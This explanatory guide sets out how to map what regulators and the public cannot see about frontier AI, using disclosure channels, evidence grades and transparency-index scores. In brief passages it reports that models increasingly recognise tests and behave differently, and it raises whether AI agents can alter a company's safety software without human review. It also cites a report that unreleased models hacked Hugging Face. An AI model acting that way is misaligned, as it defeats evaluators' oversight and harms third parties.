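# Blind spots in public knowledge of frontier AI: how to map what regulators and the public cannot see

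## What outsiders know about frontier AI and how they learn it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, which can write software, answer expert questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Frontier developers are the companies that train models at or near that level. The best known include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. There are few such companies, mainly because of the cost. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) estimate in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and that training costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Independent researchers cannot afford to build their own copy to study, so they depend on information from the companies, and much of it never reaches them.

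A blind spot is a question about frontier AI that a particular observer needs answered but cannot answer from the information available to them. A state official may have read a document that no journalist has seen, so the two can have different blind spots. On some questions, the developer knows no more than anyone else.

Outsiders cannot always tell which companies count as frontier developers. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a transparency law for these companies, covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and puts heavier duties on those with revenue above $500 million a year. An outsider can apply the computing test only if the company reveals how much computing power it used, and companies often don't. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the department must consider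 whether anyone other than the developer can verify who is covered when it recommends changes to the definitions, due by January 2027.

### Who can see a model at each stage of its life

To train a model, developers first collect and filter an enormous body of text, images and other data, then process it on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. They refine the resulting model with worked examples and with rewards for good answers. Staff may then use the model for work inside the company, which is called internal deployment. The company tests it for dangerous abilities and for faults, sometimes with outside help. If the company releases the model, it usually keeps it on its own servers and sells access through an app or a programming interface. Some developers instead publish the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, for anyone to download.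 Once a model is released, other people use it and build products on it.

The order is loose, since testing and internal use overlap and some models are never released. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) put the time a model spends inside the company at months. A year later, Axios' *The AI twilight zone* put it at weeks, with staff able to see early training results on future models months ahead. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects the interval to grow by default.

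| Stage | What the developer sees | What regulators and appointed evaluators see | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Everything it records | Whatever a law or an agreement entitles them to | What the company chooses to publish |
| Internal use | Its own logs and staff reports | In California, periodic summaries of risk assessments | Very little, mostly through the press |
| Testing | All its results | The tests their access allows | Selected results, usually at release |
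| Release | The full model | The full model or the product, depending on access | The product and the documents that come with it |
| Use by others | Traffic on its own servers, but not copies that people download | Incident reports, where a law requires them | Their own use, outside studies and news |

### Six channels out of the company

Outsiders learn the most from what developers choose to publish, including research papers, blog posts and system cards, which describe a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. Only the developers could write most of this material, which makes it valuable, but they also decide what to include. The best voluntary evidence is a result that outsiders can check without access to the model. For example, one of Anthropic's mathematicians proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem more than 150 years old, using a Claude model that the public didn't have.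 Other mathematicians can check the proof line by line and learn that an unreleased model could do this once, but not how often it fails or what the attempt cost.

Outsiders also learn from disclosures that the law requires. California requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, and to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for good faith, so a statement made under it deserves somewhat more weight than a blog post. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. They don't have to publish a report on a model that stays inside the company. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment,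 explains that companies design the safeguards and disclose the evidence because they hold much of the expertise, and government bodies verify that evidence. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

Outside evaluations can contradict a company's claims, which the company's own publications rarely do. In the United States, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has tested models before release under voluntary arrangements, according to AI Frontiers. But Bengio and colleagues point to earlier work in which testers with limited access or resources frequently missed bugs, so finding no problems is weak evidence that a model is safe. Models have also become more likely to recognise when they are being tested and to behave differently.

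Once a product is on sale, anyone with an account can measure it and others can repeat the measurement, which no other channel allows. But these tests cover only the released version, and good scores can mislead. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which models that researchers had adjusted to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores barely changed. Testers may also be unsure what they are measuring. OpenAI built GPT-5 as a set of models with a router that picks between them, and Afridi, Ullah and colleagues (2026) warn in *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* that such designs make simple comparisons between models unreliable.

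Leaks and whistleblowers reveal things that the other channels miss. In November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen unnamed sources, who said that both companies held unreleased models far more powerful than anything on sale and that staff were debating whether to release them. With that many sources, it is hard to doubt that the models exist and that the debate took place, but the sources' accounts don't show how much more powerful the models are, or on what tests. Two months earlier, an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned after four months at the company and accused the leading labs of "gambling with our lives". Posts about the warning drew 142 million views, by Axios's count. The warning was one insider's judgement of the danger, which is worth knowing but which no outsider can test. Information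 also gets out through break-ins and accidents. AI Frontiers mentions a hacker who got into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023 and a US government employee who accidentally leaked access to at least 52 internal models of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

The last way outsiders learn about frontier AI is through incidents that harm third parties. Mills reports that unreleased models were responsible for a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. A victim has its own records and its own reasons to speak, so the developer no longer fully controls what the public learns. But such incidents inform outsiders only after the damage is done, and only if it occurs outside the developer and someone notices it.

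### GPT-4 and the turn to secrecy

AI developers used to publish much more about their models voluntarily. When OpenAI presented GPT-3 in 2020, it disclosed that the model had 175 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). That changed in March 2023, when OpenAI released the *GPT-4 Technical Report*. The report describes GPT-4 as a transformer, the standard design for language models, trained on public and licensed data and then refined with human feedback. OpenAI declined to give any further detail about the architecture, model size, hardware, computing power, dataset construction or training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications".

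The same document describes in detail what GPT-4 could do, with scores on dozens of exams, including a simulated bar exam on which it placed around the top 10% of test takers. One chart shows that OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final training loss, a measure of its prediction errors, from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. But the chart gives computing power only as a fraction of GPT-4's own, so readers can't tell how much GPT-4 used.

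Outsiders had to guess at GPT-4's size. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) made an early attempt, using that chart to estimate roughly 17 trillion parameters, nearly a hundred times as many as GPT-3. The estimate assumed that GPT-4 followed the scaling laws published for earlier models and that computer code is about as predictable as ordinary language. A model that size would have needed some 28 trillion tokens (word fragments) of training data, about twenty times the 1.4 trillion in the largest dataset anyone had reported by then. That mismatch is a good reason to suspect one of the assumptions, but the GPT-4 report gave no figure that could show which one was wrong.

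In 2023, OpenAI stopped being open about how it made its models, but it continued to report on how they behave. Afridi and colleagues credit the GPT-4 report with setting a pattern of publishing benchmark results, safety findings and admitted weaknesses together. They also find that documentation for later models in the family was scattered across system cards, product pages and release notes, and that researchers got less technical detail as the models spread into more real-world use. Some other developers remain highly open.

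OpenAI has since become somewhat more open. On 22 November 2026 its chief scientist published internal measurements of training progress, accepting that competitors would learn from them. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) reports the company's log-perplexity scores, which measure how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, and argues that the industry needs a shared measure like this for safety standards. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, the score fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and around 0.76 for a recent model.

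### Four kinds of blind spot

A blind spot is *withheld* when the company knows the answer but does not disclose it. The number of parameters in GPT-4 is the standard example.

Information is *confidential* when a regulator or an evaluator knows it and the public does not. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, by default every three months. The law exempts these summaries from public-records requests and requires the office to limit access to staff with a specific need to know. Sometimes the rules are confidential too. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that the White House had not published its framework for reviewing frontier models, although the big companies had read it. People who haven't read the framework can't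 say what it means for a model to pass.

An *unchecked* blind spot is one where the company has given an answer that nobody has verified. OpenAI's log-perplexity figures are an example. The company scored its models on a fixed sample of its internal code, which outsiders don't have, and Hindustan Times found no comparable figures from other labs.

The remaining kind is *unmeasured*, meaning that nobody has found the answer. Criminals use AI to produce scams, blackmail material and fake intimate images, and Bengio and colleagues say it is well documented that such harms occur. But systematic data on how common or severe they are is scarce, and no company has the full answer.

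Each kind of blind spot needs a different remedy. OpenAI could settle the question of GPT-4's size with one sentence. But publication often only turns a withheld fact into an unchecked one, as happened with the log-perplexity scores, and someone with enough access then has to test the claim. When information is confidential, a public authority already has it and can act on it, and the dispute is over how much the authority should pass on. Unmeasured facts cannot be published until somebody designs a study and pays for it. California's duty to send summaries covers "any assessment" of internal risk, so it yields nothing on a question the company never assessed.

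If a system card has no figure for how often a model misleads the staff who use it, outsiders cannot tell whether the company withheld the figure or never measured it. It helps to ask whether the company has measured it before asking for the result. A yes or no discloses very little, and it shows whether to press for publication or for measurement.

### What the International AI Safety Report finds missing

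The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the broadest official account of these gaps. Over 100 experts helped produce it, with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. In it, Bengio and colleagues conclude that the public and policymakers have limited knowledge of how developers build, safeguard, evaluate and deploy most advanced models. They say the least is known about systems that developers deploy internally, because outsiders neither use nor understand them. They also cite research that found thin or inconsistent disclosure about training data, AI agents, evaluations, development pipelines and safety. Their evidence predates December 2025. Since then, California's reporting requirements and OpenAI's new figures have added a little information, but the public still learned about the debate over unreleased models from anonymous sources.

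Bengio and colleagues treat this lack of disclosure separately from gaps in the science. Developers know what data they used, what safety problems came up in training and how their models did on internal tests, but they keep much of this private. Regulators with full access to company files would still face the scientific gaps, because developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, and their tests do not reliably reveal dangerous abilities before release.

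They accept that some secrecy is legitimate. Companies have trade secrets and intellectual property to protect, and withholding details about training data can make a model more secure. But it can also hide the use of copyrighted or unlicensed material and hinder safety research. Experiments have shown that filtering training data can keep a model from acquiring dangerous knowledge about biological threats, and an auditor who cannot find out what the data contains has a harder time judging whether a developer has filtered it.

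## Setting up the map: questions, observers and grades of evidence

A map of blind spots is a table. Each row is a question that someone must answer to make a decision, and each column is an observer, such as the public or a state regulator. Each cell records how good that observer's evidence on the question is, where it comes from, and the date after which nobody should rely on it. Choosing the rows is the hardest part, because a company can fully answer a badly chosen question without telling anyone anything useful.

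### Choosing the questions

One way to choose rows is to list the decisions people face and work back to the facts they need. The other is to list everything a company could disclose, such as model size, data sources and test results, and ask who can see each item. Transparency indices, which score companies on what they publish, use the second method.

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes a good case for starting from decisions. It compares the aims of data-transparency laws with the disclosures they require, and finds that the two often don't match. For example, California's Assembly Bill 2013 makes developers declare whether their training data includes personal information, but a "yes" doesn't tell people whether a model learned from their own posts. To find out, they would need a way to query the training data, and Shen and colleagues found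 no policy that requires companies to offer one. Similarly, anyone deciding whether to trust a high test score needs to know if the test questions were in the training data, which a general summary of data sources doesn't show.

Their remedy is to write down, for each aim, the least disclosure that would serve it and how someone could verify that disclosure. The same exercise works for each row of a map. "Can skilled attackers get past the model's safeguards within a week?" is a workable question because a "yes" would give a company's board a reason to delay release. "Is the model safe?" does not work because nobody can say what answer would change what they do.

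Lists have advantages too. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, agree that investors, governments and researchers make different decisions and need different facts. But they also want companies to report on standard topics in a standard format, so that readers can compare companies and follow them over time. A list can also include facts that matter to a decision nobody faces yet. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, considers what governments would need if they ever wanted to restrain AI development, including knowledge of where AI chips are and how far AI has automated AI research. A map that covered only this year's decisions might leave out where the chips are, and the chips could be very hard to trace later.

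It is best to start from decisions, because they determine how precise an answer must be and when it is needed, and then check someone else's list for questions missing from the map. An extra question deserves a row if someone can name a plausible future decision that would depend on it.

### What an observer can use

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by the state's governor, gives four tests for useful disclosure: information should be available, shareable, legible and verifiable. It doesn't define these words, so anyone making the map has to define them. On one workable reading, information is available if the observer can get it before the decision is due. It is shareable if its holder can pass it to that observer without breaking the law, exposing private data or weakening security. It is legible if the observer can understand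 it, and verifiable if someone other than the company can find out whether it is true.

OpenAI's log-perplexity scores are available and shareable, but only specialists can read them, and outsiders can't verify them. Recording which test a piece of evidence fails is useful, because a plain-language summary would make those scores more legible but no easier to verify. *The CLeAR Documentation Framework for AI Transparency*, from Harvard's Shorenstein Center, offers an alternative set of tests: comparability, legibility, actionability and robustness. Comparability and actionability are most useful for choosing the map's rows, and the California tests are most useful for filling in its cells.

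The same document can inform one observer and be useless to another. For *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build AI products and 56 policymakers. They asked respondents how important 13 kinds of information were and whether their usual AI tool provided them. To measure the gap, they put importance on a scale from 0 to 100 and subtracted the percentage who said the information was available. The average gap was 35 points for users, 22 for policymakers and 17 for builders. Only 28% of users said that current practice reflected their needs very well, against 49% of policymakers and 53% of builders.

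The three groups rated importance about equally, so most of the difference is in what information they thought they could get. Anyone can read the system cards that companies publish, but only 29% of users had heard of or used them, compared with 68% of policymakers and 73% of builders. Being online is therefore not enough for a document to count as visible in the public column of a map.

Information needs also changed with the task. For an everyday query, 12% of users put limits on what a system should be used for among the three most useful kinds of information. For a health query, 44% did. This supports tying each row to a decision, because the same person needs different facts for different decisions.

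The gap scores subtract a percentage from a rating, so they are better for ranking the groups than for measuring how badly off each one is. They also reflect what people believed was available, which may differ from what companies had published. Smith and colleagues recruited most of the policymakers through their own contacts, so those 56 people may not be typical.

### Grading the evidence

Each cell gets one of five grades.

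| Grade | What supports the answer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing this observer can get | The public on the size of GPT-4 |
| Stated | The word of the company or of an insider | OpenAI's log-perplexity scores |
| Reported | A document the company owes under a law that forbids false statements | Risk summaries sent to California's Office of Emergency Services |
| Checked | A test or inspection by an outside party with special access | An evaluator's test of a model before release |
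| Repeatable | A measurement that anyone can make again | A published test of a model on sale |

Each answer gets its own grade, even when several answers come from the same document. If an evaluator has checked a system card's figures on hacking, the card's other figures are still only stated. An answer that combines several pieces of evidence takes the grade of the weakest one it needs. The outside estimate of GPT-4's size therefore gets "none", because it depends on assumptions that nobody outside OpenAI could test.

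"Checked" can mean many things, so the cell should also record how deep the check went. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, describes four levels of depth. At the lowest, auditors test one system for a few weeks through its programming interface and mostly rely on what the company tells them. They can find glaring faults, but not hidden systems or deliberate concealment. At the next level, they spend months rerunning some of the company's own tests and interviewing its staff, but would still miss a training run the company hid from them. The two highest levels need continuous access, and according to the proposal, the top one was infeasible as of January 2026.

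An entry's expiry date should depend on how quickly its subject changes. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests reviewing a company's governance once or twice a year, training runs and releases as they happen, and the behaviour of a live product continuously. An entry can therefore expire on a set date or when something happens, such as the release of a new model version. Once it expires, its grade drops to "none" until somebody confirms the answer. Empty cells also get a date, as a reminder to look again.

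### A small example

The illustrative map below describes an imaginary developer on 5 December 2026. The developer's own column shows only whether the company has measured the answer, as far as outsiders can tell.

| Question, and the decision it serves | Public | State regulator | Appointed evaluator | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability: how often does the model on sale write insecure code? (A city deciding whether to buy it) | Repeatable; university test; until next model update | Repeatable; same test; until next model update | Repeatable; same test; until next model update | Measured; published results; until next model update |
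| Capability: can the best unreleased model break into a well-defended network? (A legislature deciding whether to require tests before internal use) | Stated; unnamed staff in the press; 31 January 2027 | Stated; same press reports; 31 January 2027 | Checked, lowest level; three-week test; until next version | Measured; evaluator saw results; until next version |
| Internal use: can AI agents change the company's safety software without human review? (A regulator deciding whether to demand changes) | None; system card searched; 1 March 2027 | Reported; quarterly summary; 1 March 2027 | None; outside its contract; until contract renewal | Measured; quarterly summary; 1 March 2027 |
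| Outside use: what share of customers use the model for surveillance? (A legislature deciding whether to require identity checks) | None; company's threat report gives cases only; 1 March 2027 | None; same threat report; 1 March 2027 | None; outside its contract; until contract renewal | Unknown; no reply to a written question; 1 February 2027 |
| Harm: how much do people lose to scams written with the model? (A bank regulator deciding whether to delay large transfers) | None; no study found; 1 June 2027 | None; no study found; 1 June 2027 | None; no study found; 1 June 2027 | Not measured; company's reply; 1 June 2027 |

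Each row shows which kind of blind spot the public has. The regulator knows whether AI agents can change the safety software, so that answer is confidential for the public. The losses from scams are unmeasured.

The surveillance row shows why the grade applies to the answer. According to Allison-Hope and Wallace, Anthropic's September 2026 threat report described a system that monitored roughly 25 million SIM cards in Mali. The finding is serious, but a report made up of cases like this can't show what share of customers do such things.

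### Deciding which gap to work on first

The emptiest row isn't always the most urgent to fill, because information is valuable when the possible answers call for different actions. If the bank regulator will delay large transfers whatever the losses are, knowing the losses doesn't help with that decision. *On robust risk-based active-learning algorithms for enhanced decision support* (2022) applies the same principle to maintenance decisions. Decision theorists measure the value of information by comparing the expected cost of deciding now with the expected cost of deciding once the truth is known.

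Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million and fully prevents a $100 million harm that will happen only if an unreleased model is dangerous. Let *p* be the probability that the model is dangerous. Without more evidence, the decision-maker will choose the smaller of a certain cost of $10 million and an expected loss of $100*p* million. Someone who knew the truth would pay for the safeguard only if the model was dangerous, at an expected cost of $10*p* million. In millions of dollars, the value of knowing is therefore the smaller of 10 and 100*p*, minus 10*p*.

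| Probability of danger | Best choice without knowing | Expected cost | Expected cost if the truth is known first | Value of knowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | No safeguard | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 8% | No safeguard | 8 | 0.8 | 7.2 |
| 10% | Either | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 50% | Safeguard | 10 | 5 | 5 |

At 0.1%, the decision-maker goes without the safeguard, and learning the truth would almost always confirm that choice. At 50%, the decision-maker buys it, and learning the truth would save 10 half the time, when the safeguard isn't needed. At 10%, the two choices cost the same on average. A decision-maker who bought the safeguard would waste 10 nine times out of ten, and learning the truth first would prevent that. So the truth is worth most when the two choices are closest in expected cost, which need not be when the facts are most uncertain.

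The same pattern appears in medicine. *Cost-effectiveness of a hypothetical cell or gene therapy cure* compares a possible cure for sickle cell disease with standard care. Perfect information was worth most, $224,100 per patient, if the health system would pay $115,000 for a year of healthy life, the price at which the two treatments were equally likely to be the better buy. At $150,000, the cure was more likely to be the better buy, and the information was worth $88,900.

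These figures assume a perfect answer, so they are an upper limit on what a real study is worth, as *Value of Information* (2017) explains. If an evaluator's test catches 80% of dangerous models and raises a false alarm on 10% of harmless ones, it is worth 6.3 instead of 9 at a 10% probability of danger. At 50% it is worth nothing, because the decision-maker would buy the safeguard even after a reassuring result, which still leaves an 18% chance of danger.

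The cost of finding out also has to be subtracted from the value of the answer, as *A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value* (2013) sets out formally. *Frontier AI Auditing* loosely estimates that an audit at its lowest level costs $300,000 to $600,000, and one at the next level about $1 million or more. At a 10% probability of danger, either audit could easily pay for itself if it was accurate enough. At 0.1%, even a perfect answer would be worth only $90,000, less than the cheapest audit costs.

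Even unlikely dangers can need early investigation. If the same safeguard prevented a harm of 10,000 instead of 100, the expected loss at a probability of 0.1% would be the same with or without the safeguard, and finding out whether the danger is real would be worth almost the full 10. Since nobody knows these probabilities precisely, it makes sense to try a low and a high guess for each row and start with the rows that rank near the top under both.

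The calculation also assumes that the decision can wait for the answer. Barnett argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI without clear warning, and should therefore act early. His premise is hard to test, but the concern is reasonable, so the mapmaker has another potential loss to subtract, the chance that the safeguard stops working during the study.

### Common errors and how to catch them

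A company that publishes nothing on a subject may still have run tests and found something. ExxonMobil's researchers modelled future global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company publicly called climate projections uncertain or speculative, according to Bommasani and colleagues. The map should therefore keep "unknown" separate from "no" and record who looked, where and when. In a survey by Smith and colleagues, 121 of the 400 respondents couldn't say whether independent audits were available, and the researchers left those answers out of the percentages instead of counting them as "no". The map should also record a company's refusal to answer separately. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors, like financial auditors, draw an adverse conclusion when a company denies them access without a good reason, but this applies only if somebody has asked.

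Mapmakers also grade claims as facts, especially when the claim is a precise number on an official form. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration randomly sampled food products and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content, as Shen and colleagues recount. Those claims were on government-regulated labels and could be tested in a laboratory, whereas training data is much harder to check from outside. So every cell marked "checked" should record who checked it and what access they had. If nobody can name the checker, the grade goes back to "stated" or "reported".

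A map can also end up listing only the gaps that people have complained about. People who don't know that AI played a part in harming them won't complain, and auditors tend to examine whatever is easiest to see. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) urges policymakers to be critical of the biases that shape the evidence they see, and to look for more evidence. Medical researchers have a method for this, called an evidence and gap map. As *Mapping reviews, scoping reviews, and evidence and gap maps (EGMs)* describes it, they fix the rows and columns before plotting the studies they find, so empty cells show where studies are missing. An AI mapmaker can do the same, then compare the rows with a list of risks that someone else drew up. This comparison would reveal omissions in a map based only on state law, because the California and New York laws, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*,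 leave out harmful social effects that emerge as people use AI.

Entries also go stale without anyone noticing. An entry from 2025 on how long models stay inside the company before release would already be out of date. A product can change while its underlying model stays the same, because the company may add a tool or relax a filter. Sorting the table by expiry date once a month shows which entries have lapsed, and all of these need another look. After a major release or a serious incident, the affected rows need review straight away.

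## Scoring what companies publish

The Foundation Model Transparency Index can save people mapping these blind spots from reading every company document from scratch. It scores AI companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. Foundation models, which include frontier models, are general-purpose models that other products build on. Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities published editions of the index in October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025. The results page, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), still lists the December 2025 edition as the latest.

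### How the index awards points

Each question, or indicator, comes with notes on what would satisfy it and an invented example of a good answer. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) has 34 indicators on what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power. It has another 30 on the model itself and 36 on what happens once people use it. A company gets one point for each indicator it satisfies, with no half marks.

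For the 2025 edition, the team asked 23 companies to report on their flagship model. Seven agreed: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. The team wrote the reports itself for six more that it considered too important to leave out, including Anthropic, xAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It searched company websites, technical papers and filings with regulators, while an AI agent searched the same sources independently. For an average of 13 indicators per company, the agent found relevant information that the human searchers had missed, while the humans did better on an average of eight. The agent also returned material that only looked relevant, so experts had to check its work. Anyone searching alone should expect to overlook published facts too, and should be slow to record that a company has disclosed nothing.

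Two team members scored every answer separately. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores and settled the rest by discussion. Each company then saw its draft scores and had a week to make a first response, which often led to long email exchanges and meetings. On average, each company clarified, corrected or updated 18.9 answers, which raised the average score by 9.7 points, nearly a quarter of the final average.

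### Two indicators for one OpenAI model

The team publishes every answer with its score and the reason for that score. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* covers o3, OpenAI's flagship model in the 2025 edition.

The first indicator covers how the company acquired its training data. The notes list the possible methods: using existing public datasets, crawling the web, using data from the company's own products, licensing data, paying people to create it, generating it with other models, or any other method. OpenAI answered with a sentence from its system card stating that it had trained o3 on information publicly available on the internet, information it accesses through partners, and information that users or human trainers and researchers "provide or generate". The scorers gave this no point because the exact methods were unclear. A reader can't tell, for example, whether OpenAI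 crawled the public pages itself or downloaded a collection someone else had made. The sentence also doesn't mention data generated by other models, so readers don't know whether OpenAI used any.

On another indicator, companies get a point for naming their web crawler and explaining how site owners can opt out. OpenAI got the point by naming GPTBot and explaining that owners can block it through robots.txt, a file with instructions for crawlers, or by blocking the internet addresses that OpenAI publishes for it. That disclosure is complete, but the owner of a news site still doesn't know whether o3 was trained on its articles. Server logs would show whether GPTBot stayed away after being blocked, but not whether OpenAI got the same articles from a partner or an older dataset.

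Neither score can be used directly in a map, so it is better to copy the company's answer from the published report. The answer that earned zero does disclose that o3's training data included information from users, so a row on that subject gets the grade "stated". The answer that earned a point also gets only "stated", and it doesn't help fill in a row on which sites OpenAI used.

### What the scores show

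The average score was 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and just under 41 in 2025.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| DeepSeek | – | – | 32 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Alibaba | – | – | 26 |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 |
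| Midjourney | – | – | 14 |
| xAI | – | – | 14 |
| *Average of all companies scored that year* | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| *Average of the nine scored in 2024 and 2025* | – | 55 | 49 |
| *Average of the six scored every time* | 36 | 54 | 43 |

Most people who study frontier AI worry about companies other than the top scorers. IBM, a top scorer, estimated the total cost of one of its Granite 3 models at $10 million, far below the hundreds of millions that a leading system costs. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta and xAI averaged only 33 in 2025. Wan and colleagues found that the least open developers' models had probably used the most computing power.

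Companies disclosed least about what went into their models and what happened after release.

| Area | Average share of points, 2025 | What companies disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Size and make-up of training data | 15% | Eight of the 13 companies earned no points |
| Use after release | 25% | No company gave detailed figures on how much people use its flagship model |
| Training compute | 26% | Only IBM and Writer gave the computing power used in the final training run |
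| Impact, including who uses the model and in which products | 29% | Alibaba, Amazon, DeepSeek and xAI earned no points |
| Risks | 32% | Four companies tested for risks before release and published the results at release |
| How the company releases and updates the model | 69% | Every company published terms of use and a log of changes |

A narrower 2026 report by the nonprofit Partnership on AI covers how 13 organisations publish the impacts of their models.

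Published test results are hard to interpret. Twelve of the 13 companies published results from tests of what their model could do, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat those tests. No company disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions.

### Did companies become less transparent?

The average score fell by 17 points between 2024 and 2025, mostly because the team scored a different set of companies. Five developers from the 2024 edition were missing in 2025, and they had averaged about 63. The four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged 21.5. The average for the nine companies scored in both years fell by only six points, so the change in companies accounts for the other 11.

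Even those six points come from comparing answers to different questions. The team kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged, adapted 36 and wrote 55 new ones. Some became stricter. In 2024 a company could earn a point for describing several of its model's capabilities in general terms, but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained for. Others became easier. For example, companies now had to name only their five largest data sources instead of all of them. Because the changes went in both directions, nobody can convert a 2024 score into a 2025 one.

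The way the team collected evidence has also changed twice. In 2023, it searched for public information. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) kept all 100 indicators but asked companies to write their own reports, which could include facts they had never published. The companies added new information on 16.6 indicators on average. Much of the 2024 rise in scores therefore came from companies answering the team's request. The public learned more, but the rise is weak evidence that companies had become more open in general.

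In 2025, the seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, and the six whose reports the team wrote averaged 25. The first group seems to have been more open anyway, but that appears to explain only part of the gap. Wan and colleagues compared the two groups on six indicators that the team could check without a company's help, such as whether the model's weights are public. The first group satisfied 4.6 of the six on average and the second 3.5, a much smaller difference than the one in total scores. This is a rough test with only six indicators, but it suggests that a company loses many points by not writing its own report.

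This makes Mistral's fall from 55 to 18 hard to interpret. Mistral wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025. Its flagship also changed, from a model whose weights anyone could download to one that Mistral keeps closed. The switch to a closed flagship is a real change in conduct, but the exact size of the drop doesn't mean much.

Meta's fall from 60 to 31 is better evidence, because Meta wrote its own report both times. Meta was four points behind IBM in 2024 and 64 points behind in 2025. A stricter set of questions would have lowered both companies' scores, but IBM's rose by 31 points. The new questions may suit a company like IBM that sells mainly to businesses, though that is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 but not for Llama 4.

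The most direct evidence comes from asking the same company the same question in both years:

| Company | Question | 2024 answer | 2025 answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | How much training data? | 1.2 trillion tokens | None |
| OpenAI | Who provided the computing power? | Microsoft Azure | None |
| Meta | What chips, and how many? | 16,000 Nvidia A100s | Type of chip and hours of use, but not the number |

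Wan and colleagues chose these as examples, so they show that companies stopped disclosing some facts, but not how common this was. Companies also became less willing to take part. According to Stanford CRFM, 74% of the companies the team contacted agreed to submit a report in 2024, and 30% did in 2025.

There is good evidence that some large developers disclosed less in 2025, especially Meta and, to a lesser extent, OpenAI. But the 17-point fall is a poor measure of that decline, because most of it comes from a change in the list of companies.

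### What a score leaves out

The index records whether a company has answered a question, not whether the answer is true or reassuring. One indicator covers how the company prevents theft of its model's weights. According to the notes in OpenAI's report, a company earns the point either by describing its security measures or by disclosing that it has none. Either answer is useful to an outsider, but a buyer would be seriously mistaken to treat the point as a sign of good security. The scorers don't inspect companies' security, so a point normally supports only the grade "stated". Public weights are an exception, since anyone can confirm that they are available by downloading them.

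In 2025 the team also began to award a point when a company said it lacked information and named another party that held it. IBM got 80% of the points for usage data and Writer got all of them, although both said they lacked information about how their business customers use the models. The rule is sensible because researchers learn whom to ask next, but a company can score high on usage data without the public knowing how people use its models.

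Every indicator counts equally, so disclosing the water used in training adds as much to the total as disclosing tests for dangerous abilities. Companies with similar totals can also disclose different things. Google scored 41 and Amazon 39, but Google satisfied ten indicators that Amazon didn't and missed eight that Amazon satisfied. Someone choosing between them would do better to check the few indicators that matter to the decision than to compare totals.

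A refusal to disclose scores no points, but it can help classify a blind spot. For 27 indicators, Anthropic responded that the information is proprietary. That implies the company has it, so anyone mapping blind spots can provisionally record those answers as withheld rather than unmeasured. A bare "not disclosed" doesn't indicate whether the company has the information.

The index covers one released model per company, chosen in May 2025, so it leaves out anything a company has built but not released. Its entries for o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 no longer describe current flagships, because all three developers have since released newer models. The indicators are still a good list of questions to ask about those newer models.

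The Stanford centre behind the index has partnerships with several of the companies it scores, including Google and IBM. Wan and colleagues disclose this and state that it did not affect the results. The team publishes its reasons for each score, so a sceptical reader can check each of IBM's 95 points.

### Training-data summaries in the European Union

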